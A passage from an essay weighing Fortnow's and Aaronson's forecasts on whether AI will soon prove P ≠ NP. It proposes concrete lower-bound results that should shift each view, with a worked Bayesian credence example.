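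Fortnow and Aaronson differ mainly on this point, and the evidence is mixed. Fortnow's strongest reason for pessimism is that nobody has a viable approach, but few people saw an approach to the matrix multiplication bound either. Gasarch wrote in late November that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove one. In January he had expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in 10 to 20 years, and it came that autumn. Fortnow admits that he failed to imagine AI finding proofs so soon and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence about P versus NP.

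Experts write about their forecasts when a problem is solved unexpectedly, and much less often when it stays open as they expected. No AI system has yet proved a superpolynomial lower bound for programs or circuits of the general kind that P ≠ NP requires. Aaronson feels that a proof is near, but he is guessing that progress on arithmetic circuits will carry over to P versus NP.

#### What should change their minds

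Fortnow has named results that would count against his forecast. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, he suggested that readers try proving the quadratic lower bound for SAT mentioned earlier, or proving that every problem in BPP has a subexponential algorithm without random choices. He predicted that they would fail at both. If an AI system proved either, he would have good reason to reconsider his forecast, especially if the method was new.

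Gasarch's post on matrix multiplication suggests another test, which is to prove the n^2.25 lower bound for Boolean circuits. He expects the bound to hold there and thinks a proof is probably a long way off, though he jokes that we should just wait 35 days. Two n × n matrices have N = 2n² entries, so n^2.25 is proportional to N^1.125. Even for matrices of 0s and 1s, this would far exceed the known bounds of about three gates per input. An AI proof would not establish P ≠ NP, but it would show that AI can extend a lower bound from arithmetic to general computation.

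Aaronson should become less confident if stronger models keep proving theorems about arithmetic circuits but nothing comparable about Boolean ones. The absence of a proof would change his mind only slowly. Suppose someone is 60% sure that a proof is near, with a 50% chance of appearing each year, and 40% sure that it is far away, with a 1% chance each year. Their credence that it is near falls to 43% after one year without a proof and to 16% after three. A new barrier could change his mind much faster. If someone proved that the methods behind the November lower bounds can't work for Boolean circuits, those bounds would no longer be much reason to expect a proof of P ≠ NP soon.
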